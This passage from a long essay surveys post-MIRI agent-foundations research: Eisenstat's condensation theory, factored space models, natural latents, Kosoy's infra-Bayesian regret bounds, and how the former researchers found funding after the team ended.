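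There is little sign that donors pushed Demski in this direction. He told them in his appeal that he might change his mind and work on something else, and the grant he received was for a plan built around tiling. He says he set aside decision theory because he wanted a more realistic model. Slow progress on the updateless version may also have mattered, though he does not say so. Both reasons would have applied at MIRI. He made the change about two years after leaving, by which time AI systems were doing much of the programming at the leading companies and when to trust them had become a practical question.

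## Did the direction change? Eisenstat and Garrabrant on concepts

Demski's model of trust assumes that people and an AI describe the world in the same terms. Two other theories by former team members deal with where such terms come from. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, gives conditions under which two minds that organise the same information well must end up with matching concepts. Factored space models, which he, Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors published in December 2024, can include both detailed and abstract descriptions of a system in a single account of cause and effect.

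### Sorting information by the questions it helps to answer

In ordinary information theory, which Claude Shannon founded, the aim is to record everything in as little space as possible. The result is often unreadable until somebody unpacks all of it. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains Eisenstat's alternative by describing an information desk. Guests arrive with questions from a fixed list and may ask several at once. The clerk answers from notebooks tagged with the questions they help answer, and has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the guest's questions. The aim is only to minimize the amount of text the clerk has to fetch, however much shelf space the notebooks take up.

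In the mathematical version, the questions are "given variables", quantities whose values somebody may want to know. The notebooks are latent variables, and the tags form a "contribution relation" between the latents and the given variables. The latents tagged with a question must be enough to work out its answer exactly. The size of a latent is its entropy, the average number of bits it takes to write down its value. One toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit.

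Suppose A, B and C are the results of three fair coin tosses. Question X asks for A and B, and question Y asks for A and C. The table compares three ways of organizing the results.

| Notebooks | Bits stored | Bits read for X | Bits read for Y | Bits read for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (tags X and Y), B (tag X), C (tag Y) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| One notebook with all three tosses (tags X and Y) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
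| One notebook for X and another for Y | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The clerk must read at least the entropy of the answers, which is 2 bits for either question alone and 3 for both. Filing the tosses separately achieves this minimum every time. With a single notebook, the clerk reads an unneeded toss whenever a guest asks only one question. If each question has its own notebook, the clerk reads A twice for a guest who asks both. The theory does not penalise the extra bit of storage itself, so it can only penalise this arrangement because guests sometimes ask several questions at once.

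Eisenstat scores a condensation in two ways. The simple score is the sum of the entropies of all the notebooks fetched. The conditioned score counts only the information each notebook adds to the notebooks that have all of its tags and more, because the clerk always fetches those too. For example, a notebook on fluid mechanics can be shorter if the clerk is sure to have the one on differential equations. Eisenstat calls a condensation "perfect" if, for every set of questions, its conditioned score equals the entropy of the answers.

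### When two condensations must agree

Suppose somebody else files the same three tosses in notebooks called T, P and Q. T has tags for both questions, P only for X, and Q only for Y. If this system is also perfect, T has to be equivalent to A:

1. To answer X, the clerk reads T and P. They determine X and together contain 2 bits, which is all the information in X, so they can't contain anything else. X therefore determines T.
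2. By the same reasoning, Y determines T.
3. X and Y have only A in common, because B and C are unrelated tosses. T can therefore contain only information about A.
4. If T left out part of A, P and Q would both have to supply it, and a guest with both questions would pay for it twice. T therefore contains all of A.

The other notebooks may differ. P could record B, or it could record "A xor B", which is 1 if the two tosses differ and 0 if they match. Anyone who knows A can work out either from the other. So Eisenstat's theorem on perfect condensations compares each latent together with all those above it, which are those that have all of its tags and more. This combined information in either system determines the corresponding information in the other. In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) calls the agreement "cumulative" because two systems may distribute the same information differently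 among the levels.

A perfect condensation doesn't always exist. Suppose three questions have the answers A, B and A xor B, where A and B are independent fair bits. Any two of the answers are independent, so they share nothing that a notebook could hold, yet together they determine the third. A perfect system could have only one notebook for each question, and a guest who asked all three would read 3 bits to get 2 bits of information. The same pattern of three variables was an obstacle to Garrabrant's 2021 method of inferring time from data. Demski adds that in some cases even an approximately perfect condensation is impossible.

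### How far the agreement extends

Real data rarely allow a perfect score, so the theory's usefulness depends on a more general theorem for imperfect condensations. This theorem limits how much information in one system's latents can be missing from a suitable group of latents in the other. The limit is informative only if it is small, so Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, looks for conditions that keep it small, and calls one set of them "almost perfect condensation". Roughly, these conditions require that each observation dep­end on only a few latents, that any large enough share of the observations a latent affects reveal its value, and that groups of latents share little information beyond the latents they have in common.

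If no two latents affect nearly the same observations, the latents of two such systems should match one to one. Without that condition, a small set of latents in one system still determines each latent in the other. In Eisenstat's example, someone draws biased dice from a bag and rolls each many times, and each observation is the sum of two rolls of different dice. Each die's bias affects many of the sums, so a large enough sample of sums reveals it. Two people who each find an almost perfect condensation of the sums should both have latents that stand for the biases. Eisenstat considers the example artificial and would like better ones.

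More natural examples often break the conditions. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's position and another the shape of a branch. Someone who never looks at the branch will not know the tree's approximate shape, but the theory requires the tree's latent to be recoverable without details of the branch. The conflict is mild if the tree is far larger than the branch, but serious for things of intermediate size, which most scenes contain.

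Eisenstat has a similar problem with random walks, in which a quantity goes up or down by chance at each step. One can describe a walk by its position at a few chosen times, then add positions in between. Two people who choose different times will not have matching latents. Eisenstat expects at most that a few positions in one description will roughly determine each position in the other. The claim that good concepts are the same for everyone is therefore strongest where the data come from a modest number of distinct causes, as with the dice, and much weaker for continuous processes.

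### Factored space models

Garrabrant studies how to divide up the process that produces the data. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) represents every possible state of the world as a combination of values, one for each of several factors, so the space of possible states is a product Ω = Ω₁ × Ω₂ × … × Ωₙ. The factors are independent sources of randomness, and every other variable is a function of them. The paper reframes finite factored sets, and a variable's history is still the smallest set of factors that determines it. Garrabrant used to call variables orthogonal if their histories share no factor, and the paper calls them "structurally independent".

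Two coins, A and B, show how this differs from ordinary independence. If B is fair, the coins differ half the time whatever A shows, so A is independent of A xor B (whether the coins differ). But if B lands heads with probability 0.9, the coins differ with probability 0.1 when A is heads and 0.9 when A is tails, so A carries information about A xor B. A and A xor B were independent only because B was fair, whereas A and B are independent whatever their biases.

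The histories show the difference without any probabilities. The history of A contains only A, while the history of A xor B contains both coins, so the two variables share a factor and are not structurally independent. Garrabrant and his co-authors illustrate this by making A slightly unfair instead of B. This is a mistake, because A and A xor B stay independent as long as B is fair, but it does not affect the theory. Garrabrant's 2021 theorem still holds in the new models, so variables are structurally independent exactly when they stay independent whatever the factors' probabilities.

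The theorem also covers independence given what we already know, which requires a more careful definition of history. Suppose we learn that the two coins match. We can then infer B from A, although the coins were independent before. The history of a variable given some fact is the smallest set of factors that determines the variable and that the fact does not tie to the remaining factors. Given that the coins match, the history of A contains both coins.

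### What the models add to causal graphs

A causal graph has arrows from causes to their effects, and researchers use a rule called d-separation to read off which variables are independent. The rule can fail when one variable is calculated from others. Consider the energies of all the particles in a gas, their average, and a thermometer reading that equals the average plus some random error. Once we know the average, knowing the individual energies doesn't help us predict the reading. Once we know the individual energies, knowing the average doesn't help either, because we can already calculate it. By an axiom of d-separation, these two facts together imply that the reading is independent of both the energies and the average. But the reading depends on the average, so no causal graph of the three variables shows exactly the independences that hold.

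Structural independence does not satisfy this axiom. In a factored space model, the average is just another function of the factors and needs no special treatment, so researchers can describe the particles and the temperature in one model. The usual alternative is to build a separate causal model for each level of detail and then define transformations between them.

Garrabrant and his co-authors also show how to turn any causal graph into a factored space model. If the graph says that rain affects whether a road is wet, the model has three factors: whether it rains, whether the road would be wet if it rained, and whether the road would be wet if it didn't rain. The history of the rain contains only the first factor, while the history of the wet road contains all three, so the rain counts as earlier.

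However, the framework does not choose the factors. Any set of observations has a trivial model with a single factor, in which no two variables that can vary are structurally independent. The definitions also cover only finite spaces. The paper mentions the interpretability of neural networks, the study of what happens inside trained systems, as an application of interest but does not develop it. So far the work has produced a more general language for causation and a proof that it agrees with the old one where both apply.

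Condensation and factored space models overlap, although they use different terms. In the example with three tosses, if the factors are A, B and C, the history of X is A and B, and the history of Y is A and C. These histories match the notebooks tagged with each question. The theories differ when the answer to a question does not reveal the factors behind it. If the only question is whether A and B match, its history contains both tosses, but its answer is a single bit. A good condensation stores only that bit, because condensation organises what people want to know, whereas a factored space model describes what produced it.

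Bias in a coin can also make condensation favour one description over another. A toss that comes up heads 90 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If B is biased in this way and A is fair, A xor B still takes a full bit to store on its own. The simple score therefore ranks a notebook for B above one for A xor B, much as the same kind of bias can favour colour over "bleen" in Garrabrant's theory. The conditioned score ranks the two notebooks equally, since a clerk who has A can convert either into the other.

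### Natural latents, a close relative from outside MIRI

John Wentworth and David Lorell developed a similar theory outside MIRI's team. Their paper *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the same observations but explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent Bob uses. Both latents have to explain how the parts of the observations are related, so that the parts are independent once the latent is known. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. For example, the unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls.

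Alice gets her guarantee exactly when her latent also has what they call redundancy, meaning that each part of the observations is enough on its own to determine the latent. A bicycle's colour is roughly redundant in a photograph, because any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows it. A latent with both properties is a natural latent. Temperature is a natural latent for distant regions of a gas in equilibrium, since the regions have the same temperature and their details are otherwise unrelated.

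The proof for two parts is short. Bob's latent mediates between the parts, so it must contain everything they have in common. Alice's latent can be read from either part, so it is something they have in common, and Bob's latent therefore determines it. For the converse, Bob could choose one of the parts as his latent, since either part trivially mediates between the two. Alice's guarantee covers this choice too, so each part must determine her latent.

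The theorems tolerate small errors. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two rounds of 1,000 tosses each. Unless the coin is very nearly fair, the same side will almost certainly win both rounds. The winning side is then approximately redundant between the rounds, and the bias mediates between them, so the bias almost determines the winner.

In the example with three tosses, A is a natural latent for X and Y. Any natural latent can be turned into a perfect condensation by filing it under every question and giving each question a notebook for whatever remains. Condensation also covers concepts with different scopes. If we add a third question about an unrelated coin, no natural latent covers all three questions, because nothing is common to all of them, but X and Y still share A. A condensation keeps A under its two tags and files the new coin separately.

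Both theories assume a lot of agreement. Alice and Bob must divide their observations into the same parts, and two condensations must answer the same list of questions. Demski notes that the given variables can be concepts people already have, not just raw observations. That makes the theory more flexible, but a person and an AI would still have to agree on some concepts before the theorem could show that they share others.

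According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's approach is too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat would rather explain what different minds have in common without assuming this. Demski points out that the mathematics does not yet reflect the difference, since condensation also identifies a correct set of latents under its conditions. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists Eisenstat alongside Wentworth and Lorell, and estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the topic full time. The theory closest to Eisenstat's comes from people who were never his colleagues at MIRI, so membership of the old team is a poor guide to who was working on the same questions.

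### A first test on language models

Condensation's definitions measure how good a set of concepts is, but they give no method for finding one. Kirchner took candidate concepts from small language models and scored them, apparently for the first time. Some came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Others came from principal component analysis, an older statistical method that finds the directions in which the activity varies most. Kirchner turned the features into yes-or-no concepts, tagged each with the word positions it correlated with, and measured how many bits they saved compared with storing every position separately.

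Kirchner first used artificial data with seven hidden concepts, each present 15 percent of the time. The sparse autoencoder got 86 percent of the way to the score of the true concepts. It scored best when Kirchner counted each feature as active 15 percent of the time, although the calculation did not specify that figure. The autoencoder also did best on the openings of children's stories.

The older method, principal component analysis, won clearly on a task where GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, reads five random words and then the first word again. The relevant concept is which of 50 possible words came first. Kirchner allowed each method four yes-or-no concepts. The sparse autoencoder used them to identify four words, each present in about 2 percent of cases, which gives about 0.6 bits of information in total. The concepts from principal component analysis were each active in about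 20 percent of cases, and four such concepts can carry almost 3 bits.

Kirchner had expected the sparse autoencoder to do better. Critics of agent foundations want the theory to help researchers learn something about real systems, and here Kirchner used a score from the theory and found that an expectation about a trained network was wrong. But the result is only about which tool suits which kind of concept, in a model that is tiny by 2026 standards. Kirchner also stresses that the agreement theorem is untested. A direct test would be to train two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and check whether both find the same concepts with the same tags.

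### Why Demski has hopes for condensation

Demski had long wanted a general theory of how to organise data for use, to go with the existing theory of how to compress it. He writes that condensation is the first work he has seen that feels like progress towards such a theory. He suggests that AI researchers could condense the internal activity of a trained network to find concepts people can understand, or design new networks whose structure resembles a condensation.

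A reader of Demski's review asked why the theory should give anyone hope, since different AI systems might organise information differently, proofs about such complicated systems might be out of reach, and an AI built to be understandable might not be competitive. Demski replied that Eisenstat's theorem is some evidence that different minds will organise the same problem in similar ways, and that the theory provides a framework for proving this. He added that in condensation, understandable structure comes from organising information so that it is easy to use. A capable system might therefore be understandable because that structure is useful to it. This last point seems to me the most speculative, because the theory considers only the effort of retrieving information.

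One weakness Demski lists is that the theory, like many models of rationality, ignores how much computation is needed. He also finds the rule for fetching notebooks artificial, because a real clerk might read one notebook before deciding which others to fetch. But if the theory allowed that, the best system would store a separate compressed answer to every possible set of questions, and no shared concepts would emerge. Demski suggests penalizing storage as well as retrieval, which might restore the incentive to share. The entropy measure is also looser here than in Shannon's theory. A single toss of a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time counts as 0.47 bits, but a notebook that records it has to use a whole bit.

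He and Eisenstat were colleagues, and he wrote the review to popularise the theory, so his enthusiasm is not an outsider's judgement. It does fit the change in his own research. To know when people should rely on an AI's opinions, he needs some reason to think that they and the AI mean the same things.

### When the work began and who has taken it up

Factored space models provide little evidence about the effect of the break-up, because Garrabrant had published the central ideas by 2021. Four of the paper's six authors, including Garrabrant and Eisenstat, still listed MIRI as an affiliation in December 2024.

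Condensation is harder to date, because Eisenstat's paper appeared in 2025 but there seems to be no public record of when he started. The paper contains about forty pages of mathematics, so he may well have begun at MIRI, where secrecy would have hidden the early stages. If he did, he had the idea before he left, and independence gave him the chance to publish the theory. Either way, he was still asking which ways of dividing up the world are more than arbitrary, a question that had occupied his colleagues for years, but he was using different mathematics to answer it.

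The later work is better evidence because it clearly took place after the team ended. Demski published his review in November 2025 and a second post on condensation in January 2026. Jeremy Gillen and a co-author, Chiang, published a comparison of condensation and natural latents in March, and Kirchner published the experiments in April. Eisenstat credits Kaarel Hänni and James Cook with some of the ideas behind his current programme, and asks anyone seriously attempting its open problems to contact him to coordinate.

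Condensation began as one person's work, like most of the group's theories since 2016. Within about a year, several people, some of whom had never been on the team, were publicly explaining, testing or extending it. Most of this happened before Resolution brought Eisenstat, Demski, Gillen and Hänni together in mid-2026, so a shared employer cannot explain it. After losing their institution, the researchers were building on one another's work on this subject at least as visibly as they had at MIRI.

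## Does one small group with one agenda hold together better?

Condensation drew in other researchers mostly after Eisenstat had published the theory. Vanessa Kosoy instead set out a research programme and then built a small group to carry it out. Her learning-theoretic agenda aims at a theory of agents with guarantees like those mathematicians prove about machine learning algorithms, which limit how much worse a learner will do than someone who knew the truth from the start. MIRI used to pay Kosoy too, and her group has outlasted that support, so it is the closest available comparison with the team that MIRI ended.

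### From MIRI associate to independent laboratory

Kosoy was a MIRI research associate. She explained in a forum discussion that she received money from MIRI but was not an employee and did not know its secrets. It is unclear when the payments began. In 2020, MIRI already counted infra-Bayesianism, the agenda's central theory, among its public work. The podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed Kosoy the following March about the theory, which she had developed with Alex Appel.

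The Israeli nonprofit ALTER, which also works on AI policy and biological risks, later helped coordinate and fund the research. In mid-2024, around the time MIRI parted with its team, ALTER announced that a sister project in the United States, ALTER-US, had hired Appel. Another researcher, Gergely Szucs, was applying infra-Bayesian ideas to quantum physics. ALTER called the directions promising but reported no new concrete results, and it was separating the work more fully from its own activities. An undated donation page, *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, lists what seems to be the same project as fiscally sponsored. If it is the same project, Kosoy's colleagues had fiscal sponsorship, which MIRI declined to offer its own researchers.

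By June 2025, Kosoy and Appel were publishing as the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). Kosoy is also affiliated with the mathematics faculty of the Technion in Haifa. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal on Manifund, Kosoy names herself and Appel as the team and asks for money to hire a third researcher. The appeal raised nothing there, but in October 2026 Vinayak Pathak published a paper with Kosoy under CORAL's name, so the group seems to have found a third researcher anyway.

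According to the appeal, MIRI was one of five funders the previous year and paid Kosoy personally. MIRI's accounts show no research grants in 2025, and the October 2026 paper acknowledges only Coefficient Giving and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Kosoy therefore probably lost MIRI's funding soon after the team lost its jobs, but by then she had other funders.

### Deciding by the worst case

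Kosoy starts from Emmy's difficulty, which is that an agent smaller than its world cannot describe it exactly. Other agents make this worse. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each has a list of strategies that the other might be using. A strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on the list. If both players adopt such a strategy, each faces an opponent they had not considered. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) use a similar example in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* to explain why alignment probably needs theorems that do not assume the truth is among the learner's hypotheses.

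In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can leave some things open. The agent chooses the action with the best expected payoff in the worst case. For example, if an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7, and a correct bet pays $1, then its worst-case expected payoff is $0.40 for betting on heads and $0.30 for betting on tails, so it prefers heads to tails.

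| Choice | Expected payoff if heads has chance 0.4 | Expected payoff if heads has chance 0.7 | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $0.40 | $0.70 | $0.40 |
| Bet on tails | $0.60 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Take a sure payment | $0.45 | $0.45 | $0.45 |

The agent takes the sure payment. A Bayesian who thought every bias in the range equally likely would value the bet on heads at 55 cents and prefer it. Tossing a fair coin of its own to pick a side wouldn't help the agent. It would win half the time if the bias were fixed beforehand, but in the games that Kosoy's group studies, nature may choose the bias after seeing the bet. The toss then guarantees only 35 cents, the average of the guarantees for heads and tails.

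The agent has many hypotheses, can give them ordinary probabilities, and learns from experience which ones to rely on. It assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open.

Learning requires a special rule, because the obvious one makes agents abandon their own plans. In one example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. If a ball drawn at random is yellow, the agent gets $1. If not, the agent learns only that the ball is not yellow, and wins $1 by betting correctly on red or black. Before the draw, the best plan is to bet on black, which gives the agent exactly a 2/3 chance of getting the dollar, since it gets paid if the ball is black or yellow. Planning to bet on red guarantees only a 1/3 chance, because there may be no yellow balls.

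Now the agent hears that the ball is not yellow. If it simply updates every distribution in its set, the chance of black could be zero, because all 60 balls might have been yellow, while the chance of red is at least 1/3. The agent then switches to red and breaks its plan. Kosoy and Appel's rule prevents this by crediting each distribution with what the agent stood to win in the case that did not happen, here a yellow ball. If all 60 balls were yellow, a bet on black is now worthless, but that distribution carries a credit of 2/3. With these credits, black is worth 2/3 under every distribution and red may be worth only 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan.

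Demski studied updateless agents, which avoid a similar problem in counterfactual mugging by acting on their original beliefs. Kosoy and Appel instead changed how an agent updates.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent that uses this rule. The agent handles only one-step choices with a finite number of outcomes. In an environment with unknown probabilities like those of the coin, its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard learning agents. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. The lower regret is weak evidence of practical value, since the agent's decision rule is designed for the worst case. But none of the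 fifteen authors lists CORAL as an affiliation, so outsiders found the theory definite enough to program. Their mentor, Paul Rapoport, is apparently the same person who wrote *Understanding Trust* with Demski.

### The regret bounds of 2025

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) ask how well an agent can learn when each hypothesis is only a partial description of its environment. One of their examples is a household robot that can learn probabilities for how objects move but can only narrow down what people will do, and those people may react to what it did earlier. In each round the agent acts, sees an outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A true hypothesis gives a set of distributions over outcomes for each action, and nature may choose a different one from the set each time.

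They measure regret against the best guaranteed reward. In the coin game, an agent that knew the true range could guarantee $450 over 1,000 rounds, so one that expects to earn $430 has a regret of $20. Their main theorem limits the regret of a particular algorithm over T rounds:

Regret ≤ 2T·D + α + 2T·δ

D measures how much reward per round the agent may have to give up while several hypotheses still fit its predictions. It falls as the total error in those predictions, divided by T, falls. The quantity α limits the agent's total overestimate of its rewards, and δ is the chance that either of these limits on the predictions fails. In favourable cases all three terms grow roughly like √T, so a hundred times as many rounds means about ten times as much regret.

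The agent gets its predictions from a betting market, an idea that Appel and Kosoy took partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true and the odds keep contradicting it, its bettor makes a steady profit. No bettor can own more than the total wealth, so the contradictions have to stop. If one prediction can be wrong by at most 1, then with 1,000 hypotheses and a 1 percent chance of failure, the total error is at most ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.01), or about 12, however long the game lasts. Another bettor always bets that rewards will be lower than the market predicts, which keeps the agent from overestimating them.

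The theorem improved on two earlier results. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which came from Kosoy's master's research, dealt with bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only what that option yields. It showed that regret grows like √T for a large class of bandits with set-valued hypotheses, but its bound also grew with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses. The new bound grows only in proportion to that number. The other earlier result, by researchers elsewhere, concerned agents that move through a series of states. Appel and Kosoy reduced the growth in regret for these agents from T^(2/3) to √T. Ignoring other factors, this lowers regret over a million episodes from 10,000 to 1,000. They did not try to make the algorithm fast enough to use.

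### Predictions with several right answers

Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) replaces sets of probability distributions with plain sets of answers. Suppose a messaging app learns which emojis to suggest, and an unknown rule permits certain emojis in each conversation. The app's suggestions are correct if they include the emoji the user picks and none that the rule forbids. Leaving out the user's choice is an overconfidence mistake, which is apparent as soon as the user picks. Offering a forbidden emoji is an underconfidence mistake, which may never be detected. If the app offers a smile and a skull and the user picks the smile, that choice doesn't reveal whether the rule forbids the skull.

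When every question has one right answer, the best learner's mistakes either stay below a fixed number or grow in proportion to the number of predictions, N. Kosoy proves that ambiguity adds exactly one more possibility, in which mistakes grow roughly like √N, or on the order of 100 mistakes in 10,000 predictions. The same three rates occur in a known problem called apple tasting, where a learner can find out whether an apple is good only by biting it, and Kosoy shows how to translate that problem into hers. The paper extends the agenda's basic idea to a new kind of task, but its results do not depend on the regret bounds because it defines success differently.

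### From possible to practical algorithms

Kosoy and Pathak studied the question of speed that Appel and Kosoy had left open. They returned to the bandits from Kosoy's master's research and found a special case where a learner can run in a reasonable time and still keep its regret near √T. In this case, the options and the outcomes each fill a ball. Small changes can make the problem much harder. For example, if the outcomes fill a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, the problem becomes NP-hard, so a fast algorithm probably doesn't exist.

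Kosoy and Pathak proved the hardness results and a bound of T^(2/3) mostly by themselves. They then gave their notes to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to √T. The group's recent pace is therefore partly due to better AI tools.

### Matolcsi's objection

David Matolcsi has argued that infra-Bayesianism, given some reasonable extra assumptions, requires an agent to act as if no event had negative value, and he regards this as a significant flaw. The problem first appeared in infra-Bayesian physicalism, a version of the theory in which an agent's goals concern which computations the universe runs. Such an agent could count creating happy people as good but not creating suffering people as bad.

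A simple example shows how worst-case reasoning can lead there. Suppose an agent cares whether a certain kind of event ever happens, and can never rule out that one happens out of its view. If the event is worth 10, causing it raises the guaranteed value from 0 to 10. If the event is worth −10, the worst case already includes one somewhere, so the value is −10 whether or not the agent causes another, and the agent has no reason to avoid causing one.

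Defenders of infra-Bayesianism answer the broader complaint that it is too pessimistic by arguing that an agent can learn limits on how likely bad outcomes are. For example, an agent can learn that a person's chance of having a stroke in the next few seconds is below some upper limit, and then it need not plan for a stroke. This is a good answer for strokes, but it doesn't help in the simple case, where the agent could never find out what happens beyond its view.

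The theorems of 2025 and 2026 hold despite the objection, because they take the reward as given and concern only how much of it a learner can secure. The objection matters more for Kosoy's plans to use the theory for alignment. In her Manifund appeal, she names Physicalist Superimitation, which builds on the physicalist version, as one candidate method. Matolcsi also doubts that the first AI systems to threaten the world will be coherent enough for the theory to describe them. Kosoy guesses that researchers will still learn something useful by treating real systems as approximations to infra-Bayesian agents. Matolcsi thinks this is possible but unlikely.

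### One founder and one programme

The three papers on bandits and regret share their main definitions, and each of the later two starts from a limitation of the group's earlier work. MIRI's researchers rarely extended one another's theories so directly. But this difference predates the break-up. Kosoy and Appel were already developing infra-Bayesianism together in 2020, when MIRI was supporting both Kosoy and the agent foundations team, so institutional support cannot explain why only one group had a common programme.

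People join CORAL to work on Kosoy's agenda, whereas several members of MIRI's team had their own theories. Joining a new organisation together in 2024 would not have given those researchers a shared agenda, which they had still not agreed on by then. Kosoy is also an author of all three papers. Demski's papers on trust build on one another as well, and he too found co-authors among people he had trained. CORAL therefore looks much less unusual when compared with a single researcher and his collaborators.

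CORAL's unity also carries a risk, because a serious flaw in infra-Bayesianism would affect most of what the group has published. Demski's theorems on tiling, by contrast, would still hold if condensation turned out to be flawed. Kosoy's appeal lists a largely unsuccessful research direction among the likely causes of failure.

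## Can grants and small organisations replace a team?

Vanessa Kosoy already had other funders when MIRI stopped paying her. Abram Demski had worked full-time for MIRI since 2017. When his job ended in June 2024, he had to find his own money, colleagues, students and places to publish. Donors and several small organisations have since supplied some of each.

### What Demski lived on

In the summer of 2024 Demski applied to two funds that support work on the dangers of AI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund. SFF, which advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on grants, advanced him $10,000 and then turned down his application. At the end of the year he was still waiting for a definite answer from the Long-Term Future Fund.

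Demski's readers were quicker, and the Patreon account he had announced in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* was soon bringing in about $2,000 a month. At that rate, it would cover a sixth of the $144,000 he wanted for 2025, according to his Manifund appeal. He assumed he could earn at least $100 an hour elsewhere and asked for 60 percent of that, which comes to $124,800 for a year of full-time work. Health insurance for himself and one dependent added $19,200. MIRI had spent about $207,000 on his colleague Scott Garrabrant's pay and benefits in 2023, so Demski was asking for roughly 30 percent less. He thought he could manage on $100,000 with some compromises. His office took up half of his bedroom, and more money might have paid for a separate one.

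Demski wrote the appeal in December 2024 but didn't post it then, because he had found a private donor willing to give $100,000. It took about six months, and some lawyers' fees, to work out how to transfer the money, and they used Manifund after all. By January 2026 he had grants and donations for 2025 and 2026 and enough in reserve to last somewhat longer. He was also inviting donations for 2027.

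### The 2025 awards from the Survival and Flourishing Fund

When Demski was looking for money, the main funders of technical AI safety had turned towards applied research and basic research that is useful for governance, according to *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor's explanation of a gift to a fellowship programme. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure gives unusual work a better chance, because it favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everybody finds acceptable. As the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains, each evaluator estimates how much good further money would do for each applicant, and Tallinn decides how far to rely on each evaluator.

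In 2025, the fund recommended $34.3 million in total. These were its awards to former MIRI researchers, to theorists with related interests and to two programmes that train newcomers:

| Recipient | Recommended sum | Charity that receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| AFFINE, technical research | $165,000 | Ashgro |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | $79,000 | Ashgro |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | Half to MIRI, half to Ashgro |
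| CORAL (Kosoy's group) | $140,000 | Ashgro |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| AI Safety Camp | $200,000 | Ashgro |
| MATS | $289,000 | MATS Research |

These are recommendations, and the fund warns that some may never become grants. AI Safety Camp could collect $110,000 of its award only if it raised the same amount from other donors. The first four rows total $977,000, just under 3 percent of the round.

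The fund does not say who the two AFFINE awards were meant to pay. Demski is the most likely recipient of at least some of the money, because his MATS mentor page lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE and he secured his 2026 funding during 2025. Sam Eisenstat is less likely, because he had a much larger award of his own. There seems to be no public record of AFFINE paying anyone else.

AFFINE applied to SFF on behalf of several former MIRI members, according to a comment on the newsletter in which MIRI (2024) announced the end of the team. The commenter, who was helping to run AFFINE, wrote that it had received only "relatively small amounts of funding". The comment may refer to the 2025 awards or to an earlier bid. The 2025 money would not have supported several people for long, since $244,000 pays for about twenty months of one researcher's time at the rate Demski had asked for.

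Eisenstat's award shows that he was less independent of MIRI than its announcement had suggested. His programme had agreements with both MIRI and Ashgro, and each was to receive half of the $593,000. MIRI had decided in 2024 not to act as fiscal sponsor for the team as a group, but by 2025 it had agreed to take in money for the research of Eisenstat, who was very probably a member. The fund does not say whether MIRI was employing him or just administering his grant. His programme may have been part of the "in-house technical alignment research" that MIRI mentioned that December.

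Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, MIRI's chief executive and president, sat on the six-member panel that recommended $251,000 of Eisenstat's award. The fund publishes only the panel's total, so outsiders can't tell whether either of them supported the award. If they did, they had more hope for Eisenstat's research than for the team's work as a whole.

Kosoy's group, CORAL, had already received $50,000 of its $140,000 as an advance. The full $140,000 is slightly less than Demski's budget for one person, and CORAL had at least two researchers, so it needed other funders, which it has since found.

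### Grants compared with a salary

In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) expected its reserves to last just over two years. In January 2026, Demski could count on funding for the rest of that year and some time beyond it, so he was not much closer to running out of money than MIRI had been. MIRI's reserves had not protected his job, because his salary depended on the confidence of two senior people. Much of his income in 2025 similarly depended on the confidence of one donor.

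Working independently took more of Demski's time and effort, because at MIRI other staff had raised the money and dealt with the lawyers. He has not published a record of his hours, so nobody can say how much research he lost, but most of the extra work seems to have come in the first year, when he wrote applications that failed, looked for jobs, drafted a long research plan and arranged the transfer from his donor. After that, the reporting was light. When Manifund prompted him for an update, he wrote a brief note about what he had done and what he planned.

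Demski's appeal to donors left him free to change his priorities, though he promised to return part of the money if he took another job during the year it was meant to cover. These are generous terms for a theorist, but Demski had advantages that a younger researcher would lack. He had spent a decade in the field, published a great deal, and helped write the best-known introduction to agent foundations. His success is therefore weak evidence that donors would support an unknown researcher who wanted to spend three years on one question.

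### AFFINE as an umbrella and as a seminar

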